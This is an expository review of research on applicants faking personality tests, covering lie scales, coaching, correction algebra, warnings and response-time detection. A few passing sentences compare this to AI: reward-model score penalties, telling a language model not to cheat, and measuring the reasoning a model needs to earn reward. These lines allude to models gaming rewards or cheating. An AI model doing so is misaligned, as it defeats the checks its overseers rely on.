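The halfway cut-off catches most of the fakers, but nearly half of the people it flags are honest. The strictest flags almost no honest people but misses 96% of the fakers. Cut-offs used in practice can be this strict. For example, the MMPI-2-RF manual recommends three standard deviations above the general average for its version of L and two for K. *Introducing Machine Learning to Detect Personality Faking-Good in a Male Sample* applied these cut-offs to 135 questionnaires from an earlier faking experiment. They flagged only 12, which the study reports as 8.8% accuracy in detecting fakers.

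Gonzalez and colleagues tried combining scales instead, flagging people only if they scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above the general average on all three of L, K and S. They compared 339 community volunteers, 344 people whom organisations were recruiting or assessing, and 695 outpatients with psychological problems. Underreporting was most common in the organisational group, and the three-scale rule separated the groups best. But nobody knows which of these people were faking. The organisational group was 92% male, with an average age of 27, and candidates may really have fewer psychological problems than outpatients. The people flagged by the rule also reported fewer symptoms, as the researchers had predicted, but people who really were healthy would also report fewer.

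The experiments pooled by Baer and Miller avoid this uncertainty because the researchers know whom they told to fake. When the fakers and the honest group include about the same proportion of unusually scrupulous people, the difference in their average scores comes from the instructions and shows that faking raises lie-scale scores. But an employer also needs to know whether a particular high scorer is a faker or a scrupulous person, and this depends on how much scores vary among people who answer honestly.

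### Coached test-takers

People who know about lie scales can also evade them. The items on L are easy to recognise, so these people can admit to a little gossip and an occasional lie while still hiding anything serious.

Berry, Baer and Wetter (1995), in *Effects of Information About Validity Scales on Underreporting of Symptoms*, offered college students incentives to underreport symptoms on the MMPI-2. Some students received no information about the validity scales, some received a general description and some a detailed one. The scales distinguished the uninformed students well from a comparison group given standard instructions, but were much worse at distinguishing the informed students, whether the description was general or detailed. At least one lesser-known scale, Wsd, showed promising resistance to coaching.

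*Detecting Coached Underreporting on the MMPI-2 and MMPI-2-RF* (Bolinger, 2009) reports a better result. Undergraduates took the test normally, then retook it a week later, underreporting after being coached. Both versions of L and K still separated the two sets of answers. The two studies are compatible, because a scale can become much less accurate and still show a difference between groups. Bolinger also compared each person's coached answers with their own earlier ones, which makes small shifts easier to detect. Employers don't have earlier, honest answers from each applicant, so the 1995 comparison is closer to real hiring.

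### The algebra of correction

Suppose an applicant's test score is T + F, where T is the trait the employer wants to measure and F is the amount added by faking. Let T have a variance of 1 and F a variance of 0.25, and let the two be unrelated. Any mixture aT + bF then correlates with the trait by

a / √(a² + 0.25b²)

provided a is positive. For the uncorrected score, a and b are both 1, so the correlation is 1/√1.25 = 0.894.

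The employer now subtracts half of a lie scale from the score. If the lie scale measured only faking, this would leave T + 0.5F, and the correlation would rise to 0.970. But conscientious people really do obey more rules and gossip less, so the lie scale may also measure some of the trait. If it equals 0.6T + 0.4F, subtracting half of it removes 30% of the trait and only 20% of the faking, which makes the corrected score worse than the original.

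| Lie scale | Score after subtracting half of it | Correlation with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| None | T + F | 0.894 |
| 0.6T + 0.4F | 0.7T + 0.8F | 0.868 |
| 0.4T + 0.6F | 0.8T + 0.7F | 0.916 |
| F | T + 0.5F | 0.970 |

A modest subtraction helps only if it removes a larger fraction of the faking than of the trait. The same condition applies to uncertainty penalties on reward-model scores. The lie scale in the third row meets it even though the trait accounts for 64% of the scale's variance, because the trait varies more from person to person than faking does. So a lie scale can be useful even if it reflects the trait more than faking. In the second row, the trait accounts for 90% of the lie scale's variance, and the employer would do better to add half of the scale than to subtract it. Adding half raises the correlation with the trait to 0.908.

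The second row's correction can also change who gets the job. Suppose one applicant has a true trait level of 2 and doesn't fake, while another has a true level of 1 and adds 0.9 by faking. Before the correction, the honest applicant leads by 2.0 to 1.9. The honest applicant scores 1.2 on the lie scale and the faker scores 0.96, so after the correction the faker leads by 1.42 to 1.40. Salgado (2005), in *Personality and Social Desirability in Organizational Settings*, calls it a paradox that an honest and reliable person can appear to be lying on such a scale.

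### The red herring argument

Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996), in *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection*, called the concern a red herring. They pooled research on lie scales, which they called social desirability scales, and found that the scores did not predict school success, job performance or misconduct at work. The scores did reflect real differences in emotional stability and conscientiousness. When they statistically removed social desirability from the five broad personality traits, the traits predicted job performance as well as before.

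Removing social desirability in this way is a form of correction, so the result is good evidence that such corrections don't help employers, but weaker evidence that faking does no harm. If the trait in the worked example correlates 0.30 with job performance and faking is unrelated to performance, the uncorrected score has a criterion validity of 0.27. The harmful correction lowers this to 0.26, and correcting with the pure faking scale raises it to 0.29. Even a good correction would therefore make little difference here, and an unsuitable lie scale would make little difference even if faking were a serious problem.

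Connelly and Chang (2016), in *A Meta‐Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style*, set out to separate the possible reasons why lie scales fail to improve prediction:

- Faking has little effect on validity in the first place.
- Lie scales are poor at measuring faking.
- Lie scales measure faking but also measure real traits.

Connelly and Chang combined results from many studies in which people's personalities were rated both by themselves and by others. If a person and several acquaintances all describe that person as dependable, the agreement probably reflects the trait. Whatever appears only in the self-ratings includes exaggeration. This self-report component was negatively related to performance and would weaken the link between self-rated personality and performance, which counts against the first explanation. Lie scales partly captured the component, so they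 had some value as measures of exaggeration. But conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness influenced the scales even more strongly, and Connelly and Chang conclude that this drawback probably outweighs the scales' benefits.

Lanz and colleagues object that acquaintances are often friends who also want to present the person well. If the person and the acquaintance both exaggerate, the method counts their shared exaggeration as a real trait, so it may overstate how much lie scales measure real traits. Connelly and Chang's results also don't fit easily with the experiment by Huber and colleagues, in which the general factor in faked answers helped predict outcomes. That experiment used instructed faking and different outcomes, so the two studies may have measured different kinds of exaggeration.

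### Style or substance

Psychologists describe this as a dispute between style and substance. Some attribute high lie-scale scores to a habit of giving flattering answers (style), while others think high scorers really are better behaved than most people (substance). In *Rethinking Social Desirability Scales*, Uziel (2010) reviewed research on social behaviour, health, well-being and job performance and favoured a version of the substance view. He proposed treating impression management scales as measures of self-control, especially in dealings with other people.

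Lanz and colleagues compared lie-scale scores with behaviour, to avoid relying on people's descriptions of themselves or others. They pooled 41 samples, totalling 8,980 people, who had filled in a lie scale and played an economic game. In the dictator game, for example, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to another player. Generosity is socially desirable, so high scorers should give more if they really are better people and, Lanz and colleagues argue, less if they mostly exaggerate. The average correlation between lie-scale scores and generous or cooperative behaviour was 0.04. It was 0.07 for impression management and 0.03 for self-deceptive enhancement, and the type of lie scale made no clear difference.

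The correlation was slightly higher when the games were hypothetical (0.07) than when players could win or lose real money (0.02). This is weak evidence that the scores reflect response style, because claiming to be generous costs nothing in a hypothetical game. An experiment by Müller and Moshagen (2019), cited by Lanz and colleagues, supports both views. People with high impression management scores showed a larger gap between what they gave hypothetically and what they gave with real money, but they also cheated less on a separate task.

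Lanz and colleagues conclude that lie scales measure a mixture of style and substance, and that researchers and practitioners should stop using them. Their data support this less firmly than they suggest. Even a perfect measure of exaggeration would be uncorrelated with generosity if exaggerators were, on average, as generous as other people, which is the case in the algebra above, where F is unrelated to T. A correlation near zero therefore counts against the idea that high scorers are unusually generous, but a pure faking scale could produce it too. The players also had much less reason to fake than job applicants do. Lanz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite a review that found socially desirable answers in both low-stakes and high-stakes settings.

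### Setting suspect scores aside

An employer can also use a lie scale without adjusting anyone's personality scores, by treating a high lie-scale score as a sign that the person's other answers may be worthless. The US Army found that personality scores had an average criterion validity of 0.28 among people with low or moderate lie-scale scores, but −0.09 among people with high ones, so the personality scores were of no use for choosing between the high scorers.

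The studies that Ones and colleagues pooled could miss an effect like this. Statistical removal subtracts the same proportion of the lie-scale score from everyone, whereas the Army's result implies that personality scores are useful only up to some level of the lie scale. If few people are above that level, validity in the whole group may hardly fall. Still, Salgado reviewed the meta-analyses and concluded that social desirability does not change how well personality predicts performance, which directly contradicts the Army's finding. Part of the Army's drop may also be a statistical side effect. People who claim every virtue on the lie scale probably have similarly high scores on the personality scales, and a correlation shrinks when scores vary less. This would pull the correlation of 0.28 towards zero but would not by itself make it negative.

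If the Army result holds in other settings, employers could drop the high scorers and hire the next applicants on the list. Schmitt and Oswald (2006), in *The impact of correlations for faking on the validity of noncognitive measures*, simulated this policy under 2,304 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 runs of each. They varied the test's validity, the proportion of applicants hired, the faking measure's correlations with test scores and with performance, and the proportion of applicants removed as suspected fakers (up to 30%). Under typical conditions, removing suspects hardly changed the average performance of the people hired. The test's validity accounted for 59% of the variation in performance between conditions, and the proportion hired accounted for another 23%.

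The effect is small because personality tests predict performance weakly. With a validity of 0.20, two applicants who are one standard deviation apart on the test differ by only 0.2 standard deviations in expected performance, so replacing one with the other changes little on average. The simulation did not include the sudden loss of validity that the Army found, which would make removing high scorers more worthwhile. But it also assumed a perfectly accurate measure of faking, and real lie scales are much less accurate.

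The policy matters much more for the applicants, because removing suspects changes who gets the job, and some of the people removed will be honest. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the setting. An employer with many applicants for a few places may accept a rule that excludes some honest people. In a clinic or a court, where being labeled an underreporter can have severe consequences, they recommend avoiding false accusations as far as possible.

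### How much validity is lost under high stakes

Two recent meta-analyses measure how much validity faking removes without using lie scales, by comparing honest or low-stakes samples with motivated ones. Speer and colleagues found that validity in motivated samples was 64% to 72% of that in honest samples, depending on the trait. The loss was largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability, at about 0.08. It appeared both in the 25 comparisons with real applicants and in the 55 where researchers had told people to fake, and it remained when the outcome was managers' ratings of job performance. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that faking is a red herring.

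Loy and colleagues compared validity in low-stakes settings, such as assessments of current employees, with validity in high-stakes ones. Across unmatched studies, validity was 0.17 in 20 low-stakes samples and 0.13 in 215 high-stakes samples. In matched studies, it was 0.27 under low stakes and 0.12 under high stakes. An employer can therefore expect a validity of about 0.12 or 0.13 among applicants. It is uncertain how well the same tests would predict if applicants answered honestly. The results suggest that a perfect remedy for faking would raise validity by 0.15 based on the matched studies, but by only 0.04 based on the unmatched ones.

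Losses as large as those Speer and colleagues found also show that the simple model T + F is incomplete. If faking were unrelated to the trait, it would have to vary roughly as much as honest scores do to cut validity to between 64% and 72%. High-stakes scores would then be much more spread out than low-stakes ones, but Hu and Connelly found them slightly less spread out. A likely explanation is that people low on a trait inflate their scores more, since someone who would honestly mark 2 can go up three points and someone who would honestly mark 5 cannot go up at all. Faking would then shrink the real differences between applicants as well as add false ones.

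The practical risk for employers is relying on studies of people who already have the job. In the matched studies of Loy and colleagues, a validity of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and 0.12 to less than 1.5%. They advise employers to treat low-stakes results as provisional until they have data from real applicants, and Speer and colleagues give a similar warning. Loy and colleagues also recommend statistical corrections for faking, but the evidence on lie scales gives little reason to expect such corrections to recover the lost validity.

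## Warnings against faking

Lie scales are poor at identifying individual fakers, but employers can still use them as a threat. They can warn applicants before a test that it can detect faking and that anyone caught will be rejected. Applicants may then answer honestly even if the detection hardly works. A warning is almost free, like an instruction telling a language model not to cheat, and employers can add one to any questionnaire they already use.

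### A rumour at a retailer

In *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking*, Landers, Sackett and Tuzinski (2011) studied several years of online personality tests taken by 32,311 applicants for management jobs at a nationwide retailer. Some applicants came from outside the company, and others were lower-level managers seeking promotion. The researchers noticed that some applicants marked only 1s and 5s, and called this blatant extreme responding.

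If a test gives more points the closer an answer is to the desirable end, an applicant can get the maximum score by answering 5 to every item like "I always finish what I start" and 1 to every item like "I often lose my temper". Few honest people would get through a long questionnaire without a single 2, 3 or 4, so flagging this pattern should produce few false alarms, but it misses everyone who fakes with a mixture of 4s and 5s. Always choosing the extremes also works only with some scoring methods. NeoAcademic's *Combatting Lying on Personality Tests with Interactive Warnings* (2012), a post on Landers's blog, points out that on many tests this strategy would lead to a very low score.

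During the first year, blatant extreme responding became more common among internal applicants but not among external ones. Both groups took the same test, so the most likely explanation is that managers were passing round a rumour about how to beat it. Some internal applicants who failed took the test again, and both their scores and their rate of blatant extreme responding rose substantially. Scores would have risen somewhat without faking, because people selected for a low score tend to do better next time by chance alone, but chance does not explain why blatant extreme responding was more common at the retest than in the main sample. *Candidate Persistence and Personality Test Practice Effects*, a study of 15,338 candidates for supervisory posts at another large company, also found that internal candidates, who are best placed to hear such rumours, were more likely to retake the test.

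After twelve months, the retailer added an interactive warning. If an applicant gave only extreme answers on the first page, the warning appeared before the test continued. According to NeoAcademic, up to 6% of applicants, or nearly 2,000 people, showed blatant extreme responding, and the rate fell by about 2% after the warning was added. If this means two percentage points, blatant extreme responding fell by about a third.

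Landers and colleagues conclude that warnings deter the spread of such a rumour. Their design makes this plausible but cannot establish it, because they compared earlier applicants with later ones instead of assigning the warning at random, and the rumour may have been fading anyway. The external applicants help show that a rumour existed, but they are a poor check on the warning because their rate had not risen. Showing the pop-up to a random half of the people who triggered it would have given a much clearer answer. Even then, a warned applicant could have kept faking by switching from all 5s to a more believable mixture of 4s and 5s.

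### Ability, opportunity and motivation

People fake only if they have the ability, opportunity and motivation to do so. Moon, Daljeet and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the efficacy of faking warning types in preemployment personality tests*, classified warnings by which of these they target, and had experts check the classification. For example, telling applicants that hidden items detect faking may make them doubt their ability to fake. Telling them that their answers will be checked with former employers reduces the opportunity, and threatening disqualification reduces the motivation. One message often does several of these things.

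Moon and colleagues pooled 34 comparisons of warned and unwarned people and found that warnings reduced faking by d = 0.31 on average (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.39). Dwight and Donovan's 2003 meta-analysis of ten comparisons had found 0.23. Warnings aimed at ability, opportunity and motivation together had the largest effect, 0.36, but its confidence interval is 0.25 to 0.47, so their advantage over the average warning is uncertain. Effects varied widely between studies, and Moon and colleagues expect every type of warning to fail in some settings. Warnings reduced faking least in recruitment settings and among people who were not university students.

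Warnings probably reduce inflation among real applicants by less than 0.31, because that figure also draws on studies outside recruitment, where people often fake on instruction and there is more inflation to remove. In the meta-analysis by Hu and Connelly, real applicants' typical inflation was 0.59 for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion, so a reduction of 0.31 would remove about half of the first and 70% of the second. Speer and colleagues found that instructed faking raised single-statement scores by 0.75 on average, and 0.31 is 41% of that. If warnings removed the same share of real applicants' inflation on conscientiousness, they would lower it from 0.59 to about 0.35. Even this is probably optimistic, given the weaker results in recruitment settings.

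One experiment came close to real hiring, and none of the warnings it tested reduced faking. Feeney, Goffin and Beshai (2023), in *Applicant faking warnings*, recruited 534 online workers who believed they were under consideration for a remote customer service job. Those who wanted the job described themselves more favourably than those who did not, and their scores dropped when the researchers revealed that the job was fictitious and asked for honest answers. Participants had therefore been faking, so a lack of faking cannot explain why the warnings had no effect.

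### The Canadian military trial

The same research group tested its new warnings on 466 trainees in basic training with the Canadian Armed Forces. Feeney, Goffin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment*, asked trainees to answer as if they were applying to join, after reading one of four messages:

- The traditional warning stated that the military would verify answers and could disqualify dishonest applicants.
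- The immediate-checks warning gave examples of items that detect faking, and added that recruiters could phone references and make suspected fakers defend each answer to an officer.
- The later-checks warning told trainees that an officer would compare their answers with their behaviour during training, and that faking could land them in an unsuitable job.
- The moral appeal asked trainees to imagine a deadly attack after a careless intelligence officer, who had got the post by faking, forgot to pass on what they knew.

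| Warning | Trainees | Conscientiousness (1 to 5) | Number of extreme favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 3.77 | 14.20 |
| Traditional | 83 | 3.80 | 11.25 |
| Immediate checks | 84 | 3.58 | 7.92 |
| Later checks | 54 | 3.76 | 12.44 |
| Moral appeal | 107 | 3.74 | 11.68 |

Only the warning of immediate checks made a clear difference. It lowered conscientiousness scores compared with every other group, though not scores for emotional stability or extraversion. It also nearly halved the number of extreme answers compared with no warning, but the difference from the traditional warning was not statistically significant. Feeney and colleagues conclude that threats of prompt checks work better than moral or educational messages, and advise employers to keep their expectations modest.

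These results warrant more caution because the researchers assigned whole classes, not individuals, to each warning. With 29 to 52 trainees in a class, the 84 people in the immediate-checks group probably came from only two classes, and anything unusual about those classes would look like an effect of the warning.

The other reason is that the trial apparently had no group that faked without a warning. According to the description of the procedure, trainees who got no warning did not pose as applicants, and the researchers encouraged them to answer honestly. If 3.77 is roughly the honest level of conscientiousness, the immediate-checks warning pushed scores below it, which would make them less accurate. Oddly, though, the supposedly honest group also gave the most extreme answers. Some of these may have been sincere, since a very conscientious person can truthfully choose the top rating many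 times.

### Do lower scores mean more honest answers?

Most studies of warnings count a lower average score as a success. *Warning Against Faking* (Su, 2016), a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, tested whether reduced faking explains the drop. The largest of its three experiments had 620 online participants, who applied for an imaginary sales job knowing that the top 10% would receive $10. A randomly chosen half read a warning first. Afterwards, all participants rated how much they had faked.

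The warning lowered scores on agreeableness (d = 0.43), extraversion (0.31), honesty-humility (0.26) and conscientiousness (0.19). Participants who had read it also reported less faking (0.41). But Su found that the warning had an effect on all six traits that the drop in reported faking did not explain.

Admitted faking did statistically link the warning to scores on honesty-humility, conscientiousness and openness. Su treats this as partial support for the usual explanation, but the estimates for this link are positive, while the warning lowered scores. It seems that people who admitted more faking tended to score lower, so a fall in admitted faking cannot have lowered scores on these traits.

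Self-reports are a weak measure of whether warnings reduce faking, because someone who has just read that fakers will face consequences has a good reason to deny having faked. Su's first experiment, with 190 people, reduced this problem by having each participant draw a random number for every question about faking. Participants who drew an odd number had to answer "true" regardless of the truth, so no single answer could incriminate anyone, but the researcher could still estimate the rate of faking in a group. With this protection, warned participants did not admit to less faking than others, even though the warning had lowered their agreeableness scores. The sample was small and the method adds noise, so the experiment may have missed a real reduction. Still, the result fits the suspicion that warnings partly change what people are willing to admit.

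The warning also did little to improve prediction. Su checked 18 correlations between the six traits and three other self-reports, such as harmful behaviour at work. Only one became significantly stronger, about as many as expected by chance. Su suggests considering a moratorium on warnings in high-stakes testing, but a study of online workers competing for $10 is weak support for that.

Comparing each person's answers with their later, low-stakes answers gives better evidence. Li, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *The role of emotions as mechanisms of mid-test warning messages*, studied 1,447 applicants to graduate school at a Chinese university. Partway through a personality test, a randomly selected group saw a warning and the rest saw a neutral message. Six months later, everyone took a parallel version of the test for their own development. The warning made fakers' scores more accurate,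 apparently because they felt guilty. But it also frightened some honest test-takers into describing themselves as worse than they were. The researchers did not assign emotions at random, so the roles of guilt and fear are less certain than the effects of the warning itself.

If honest people overcorrect in response to a warning, the ranking can become less accurate even though the average score improves. Suppose an honest applicant would score 3.6 without a warning, and a weaker applicant, whose honest score is 3.0, fakes a score of 3.5. After a warning, the honest applicant answers too modestly and scores 3.4, while the faker ignores the warning and still scores 3.5. The average falls from 3.55 to 3.45, which looks like less faking, but the faker now ranks first.

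Average scores can also hide a warning's benefit. In the thesis *Once Dishonest, Always Dishonest?*, Liu (2020) examined 733 people who applied to a Chinese graduate school and later enrolled. Before the personality test, a randomly chosen half were warned that embedded items would identify people who tailored their answers, and that those people would get a zero. Liu classed applicants as fakers if they scored better on at least one relevant trait than in a retest after enrolling, by more than measurement error could plausibly explain. The warning cut the odds of being a faker by 38% (Liu misreads the odds ratio of 0.62 as a 62% reduction). Since 35% of applicants were classed as fakers overall, this corresponds to a fall from about 40% to 30%. Average personality scores did not fall significantly, so comparing only averages would have suggested that the warning had failed.

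### Applicants' reactions

A threat may also put off good candidates who did not intend to fake. Li and colleagues found that the warning made some of the Chinese applicants angry, and that angry applicants thought the test less fair, whether or not they had faked. The Canadian trainees, however, reported no more anxiety and no less fairness after a threatening message than after a mild one. The Chinese result deserves more weight because those applicants were applying for real places.

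Employers may be able to deter faking without a threat. *I Warned You! Applicant Reactions to Different Types of Warnings Against Faking* (Lammers, 2017) compared the usual threat with a message about the benefits of getting a job that suits one's personality. The friendly message reduced faking as much as the threat did, and applicants liked it much better. Combining the two reduced faking slightly more than either alone and made applicants react less negatively to the threat. This is hard to reconcile with the Canadian trial, where the warning about later checks also mentioned unsuitable jobs but had no effect. That warning emphasized the harm of a bad match rather than the benefits of a good one, which may explain part of the difference.

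### When the threatened detection does not work

Lammers also found that threats work by making applicants less confident that they can fake without getting caught. An empty threat can therefore deter people for as long as they believe it. Liu's applicants learned when they arrived for interviews that the personality test was only for research and that nobody would use their scores. A university can do this once, but an employer who tests thousands of people a year cannot expect the secret to last. At the retailer, managers had spread a method of faking within months, and news that fakers go unpunished could spread the same way. Feeney and colleagues, citing the retailer study, note that warnings lose their effect when the same applicants see them repeatedly.

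The warning then gives an advantage to applicants with inside information, because only those who still believe the threat will hold back from faking. An employer could try to make the threat real by disqualifying everyone with a high lie-scale score, but this would reject many honest applicants. Other ways of detecting faking are not necessarily better. Bogus items ask about activities or skills that do not exist, so anyone who claims them has answered falsely. Feeney's *Assessing and Preventing Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* compared 12 indicators of faking and found that bogus items were ineffective, while blatant extreme responding was among the indicators worth using.

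Telling test takers how faking is detected may also make the detection less effective. Liu's warning mentioned items that measure social desirability, and scores on such a scale fell by about 0.4 standard deviations among applicants who showed no sign of having cheated in the entrance exam. These applicants may have become more honest in general, or they may only have been careful on the kind of item they had just read about. In the second case, the scale would detect fewer of the remaining fakers.

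A weak detector does less harm if it decides only who gets a warning, not who gets rejected, because an honest person it wrongly flags loses little more than some time and goodwill. In *Testing the Efficacy of a New Procedure for Reducing Faking* (2012), Fan, Gao and colleagues had a computer look for likely fakers early in a test, warn them and let them answer again. They tried this with 157 applicants for ten university jobs and 386 students applying to join a popular club, and reported some promise along with practical problems. In the first study, only suspected fakers saw the warning, so their scores might have dropped on a second attempt anyway. The second study addressed this by assigning the warning at random. The procedure still depends on applicants not knowing what triggers the warning. At the retailer, a manager who had heard about the pop-up could probably have avoided it by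 marking a single 4 on the first page.

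## Response times as evidence of faking

A computerised test can record how long an applicant takes over each answer. This requires no extra items, and applicants cannot spot it in the questionnaire as they can the items of a lie scale. Psychologists first suggested using response times to detect faking in the 1970s, but they still disagree about whether fakers answer faster or more slowly than honest people. A related idea in AI research is to measure how much reasoning a language model needs to earn its reward.

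### Why fakers might be faster or slower

To answer "I always finish what I start" honestly, people have to think about themselves and perhaps recall unfinished projects. According to one account, fakers skip this and only judge how good the statement sounds, which is easier, so they answer faster. According to another, fakers first work out the honest answer and then decide whether to change it, so they answer more slowly. Fear of getting caught may slow them further.

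The psychologist Ronald Holden and colleagues proposed a third account in 1992, the congruence model. It predicts that people answer faster when an answer fits the role they are playing than when it does not. Someone posing as the ideal employee agrees at once with "I always finish what I start" but hesitates before admitting to losing their temper. Fakers admit to some faults because a flawless set of answers would look suspicious.

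### Making the times comparable

Raw response times mostly reflect things other than faking, such as reading speed and item length. Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, asked 72 people to answer the same items in three ways: honestly, honestly but with some embellishment, and purely according to what would look best. Compared with honest answers, embellished answers took about 13% longer, and answers chosen purely to look best took about 4% less time. A person one standard deviation slower than average took about 30% longer overall. Averaging over many items doesn't remove that difference, so a slow reader can look like someone who is embellishing.

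Holden's procedure deals with this in three steps:

1. Replace times under 0.5 seconds with 0.5, and times over 40 seconds with 40.
2. For each person, subtract that person's average time and divide by the standard deviation of their times.
3. For each item, do the same again, using the average and standard deviation for that item when people answer under ordinary instructions.

Suppose two applicants each take 6 seconds to answer an item. The first averages 4 seconds per item with a standard deviation of 1, so the second step gives a value of +2. The second applicant averages 8 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, which gives −1. If the item is long, and people's values on it average +1 with a standard deviation of 1, the third step changes these values to +1 and −2, so 6 seconds counts as slow for the first applicant and fast for the second.

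The second step also gives everyone the same average, so an applicant who answers every item quickly because of faking looks the same as someone who reads fast. The procedure can therefore test the congruence model, which is about differences between one person's answers, but it cannot show whether fakers are faster or slower overall.

*Faking Fast and Slow* (Fine and Pirak, 2016) also compares each person's response times with their own baseline from the same test session. With a sample cut-off, this method correctly classified 26% more cases of faking than a comparison with group norms, and produced 53% fewer false alarms. But a personal baseline is useful only if the applicant answers the baseline items honestly.

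### What the experiments found

A 2016 meta-analysis of 16 studies compared the response times of people answering honestly with those of people told to fake. The average difference was d = 0.20 for people told to make a good impression and d = 0.39 for people told to make a bad one. If times follow bell curves, the best single cut-off for a difference of 0.20 would classify about 54% of people correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. *Could Time Detect a Faking-Good Attitude?* (Roma, Verrocchio and colleagues, 2018) cites the meta-analysis once as showing that fakers are faster and once as showing that they are slower.

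In their own experiment, fakers answered more slowly. They randomly assigned 135 male graduates to take the MMPI-2-RF either honestly or as applicants for a job they wanted, and either at leisure or as fast as possible. They warned the fakers that the test contained features meant to detect faking and told them to avoid detection. The last row of the table gives scores on the test's lie scale, which has a general average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

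| | Honest, at leisure | Faking, at leisure | Honest, hurried | Faking, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1–112 (minutes) | 7.5 | 11.6 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| Items 113–224 (minutes) | 10.6 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Items 225–338 (minutes) | 12.6 | 13.9 | 9.7 | 11.1 |
| Lie-scale score | 48.5 | 64.2 | 48.0 | 70.5 |

Without time pressure, fakers took almost six minutes longer than honest participants, and about 70% of the extra time came in the first third of the test. Roma and colleagues suggest that the fakers were still learning their role. A formula using six measures of time classified 93.3% of participants correctly, but the researchers tested it on the same people they had fitted it to, so it would be less accurate with new people. In an earlier study, *Incremental Validity of Response Latencies for Detecting Fakers on a Personality Test*, Holden and Hibbs (1995) classified about 82% of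 students correctly in a simulated job application.

Shoss and Strube, by contrast, found that students answered faster when faking. According to Jarrett (2011), in *How not to spot personality test fakers*, they had 60 students take a personality test three times: honestly, to make a good general impression, and to suit a job in either public relations or accountancy. If the students took the honest test first, practice may explain some of the difference, because they had already seen the items.

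Shoss and Strube, in *How do you fake a personality test?*, mainly studied how response times vary within a test. Honest people are quick when they strongly agree or disagree and slower when they choose an answer in between, so a graph of their times looks like an upside-down U. This curve should flatten if fakers adjusted honest answers or judged only desirability, but it did not, and for the public relations job it became steeper. Shoss and Strube conclude that fakers imagine an ideal candidate and consult that image much as honest people consult their image of themselves. This resembles Holden's idea of playing a role, but it makes faking harder to detect, because a faker's curve then looks like an honest person's.

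The instructions may explain part of the conflict over speed, because participants who had to fake without getting caught had more to think about than students who only had to make a good impression. The methods people use to fake also vary. In *Faking in Self-Report Personality Scales*, Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler (2025) analysed 533 accounts in which participants described how they had faked, and identified 35 behaviours, including role-playing and attempts to avoid detection. Participants often combined several of these behaviours, and the combinations probably take different amounts of time.

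The congruence model allows for some of this variety, and Christine Lambert's thesis *Identifying faking on self-report personality inventories* (2013) found support for it. But most of the supporting studies used scales of at least 60 items and warned people that the test could detect faking. A 2022 reanalysis of two German data sets tested the model on short scales given without a warning. On a 12-item extraversion scale, people who were faking good took longer than the control group to give answers that made them look introverted, as the model predicts. The reanalysis found no other significant difference between fakers and the control group on this scale, and no support for the model on a 16-item scale measuring enjoyment of thinking.

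Holden's method also proved hard to use with the short scales, because it compares the times of a person's favourable and unfavourable answers and so needs some of each. Of the 76 people who faked high extraversion, only 20 gave both kinds, compared with 69 of the 86 in the control group. The method could not be used on the most thorough fakers, so an employer who relied on timing would miss them, although many could be identified from their answers alone.

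### Estimating which answers were faked

Seitz and Ulitzsch propose that fakers can be fast or slow depending on how they fake, and that the same person may switch methods during a test. Their statistical model assumes that each answer comes from one of three strategies:

- Honest: the answer depends only on the person's traits.
- Edited: the answer depends on the person's traits and on what would look good.
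- Purely faked: the answer depends only on what would look good.

To find out what would look good, the researchers used ratings from 74 people, who judged how desirable every possible answer to every item would be in an applicant for police training. This lets the model handle items on which a moderate answer looks best. The model then calculates the probability of each observed answer and its response time:

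P(answer and time) = sum over the three strategies of P(strategy) × P(answer given strategy) × P(time given strategy)

An invented example shows how response time adds to the evidence. Suppose an applicant quickly gives an item the top rating, and the three strategies have the probabilities below. The values for time are relative likelihoods.

| | Honest | Edited | Purely faked |
|---|---|---|---|
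| Probability of using the strategy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a top rating | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Relative likelihood of such a quick answer | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Resulting probability, ignoring time | 27% | 27% | 47% |
| Resulting probability, using time | 23% | 17% | 60% |

The model has no fixed time cut-off, and a quick answer can still be honest. It also estimates each person's general speed and how long each item usually takes.

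Seitz and Ulitzsch applied the model to 1,824 applicants for police training in Germany, using 31 items on emotional stability, extraversion and conscientiousness. They estimated that about 49% of the answers were honest, 26% edited and 25% purely faked. The median times were 5.9 seconds for honest answers, 6.5 for edited ones and 4.7 for purely faked ones. The difference between the two kinds of faking could explain why fakers are fast in some experiments and slow in others. The slower times for edited answers partly reflect the model's assumption that editing adds time, though the researchers' experiment with 72 people supports that assumption. The model does not assume that pure faking is fast.

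The model classed every answer as honest for 614 applicants, about a third of the total. Only 17 appeared to have purely faked every answer. Less conscientious applicants tended to use more extreme strategies (a correlation of −0.31), which fits the earlier suggestion that people low on a trait inflate their scores more. The estimated share of purely faked answers ranged from 8% on one item to 52% on another, so test designers could use such results to replace the items most often faked.

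Nobody knows which of the police applicants' answers were faked, so the researchers checked accuracy on simulated data. The model identified the right strategy for 63.3% of answers, and for 58.5% without response times. Calling every answer honest would have been right about half the time, if the simulated applicants resembled the real ones. The model's accuracy figures are optimistic because the researchers generated the data from the model itself. They recommend looking at general trends for a person or an item rather than relying on the classification of a single answer. They have not yet tested whether scores adjusted by the model predict job performance better than ordinary scores.

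### How often a flag is right

The lie-scale example assumed that 30% of applicants fake. If fewer do, honest people will make up a larger share of those a check flags. Suppose a response-time check flags 70% of fakers (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of honest people (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 people.

| Share who fake | Fakers flagged | Honest people flagged | Flagged people who faked |
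|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 78% |
| 30% | 210 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 60% |
| 6% | 42 of 60 | 188 of 940 | 18% |

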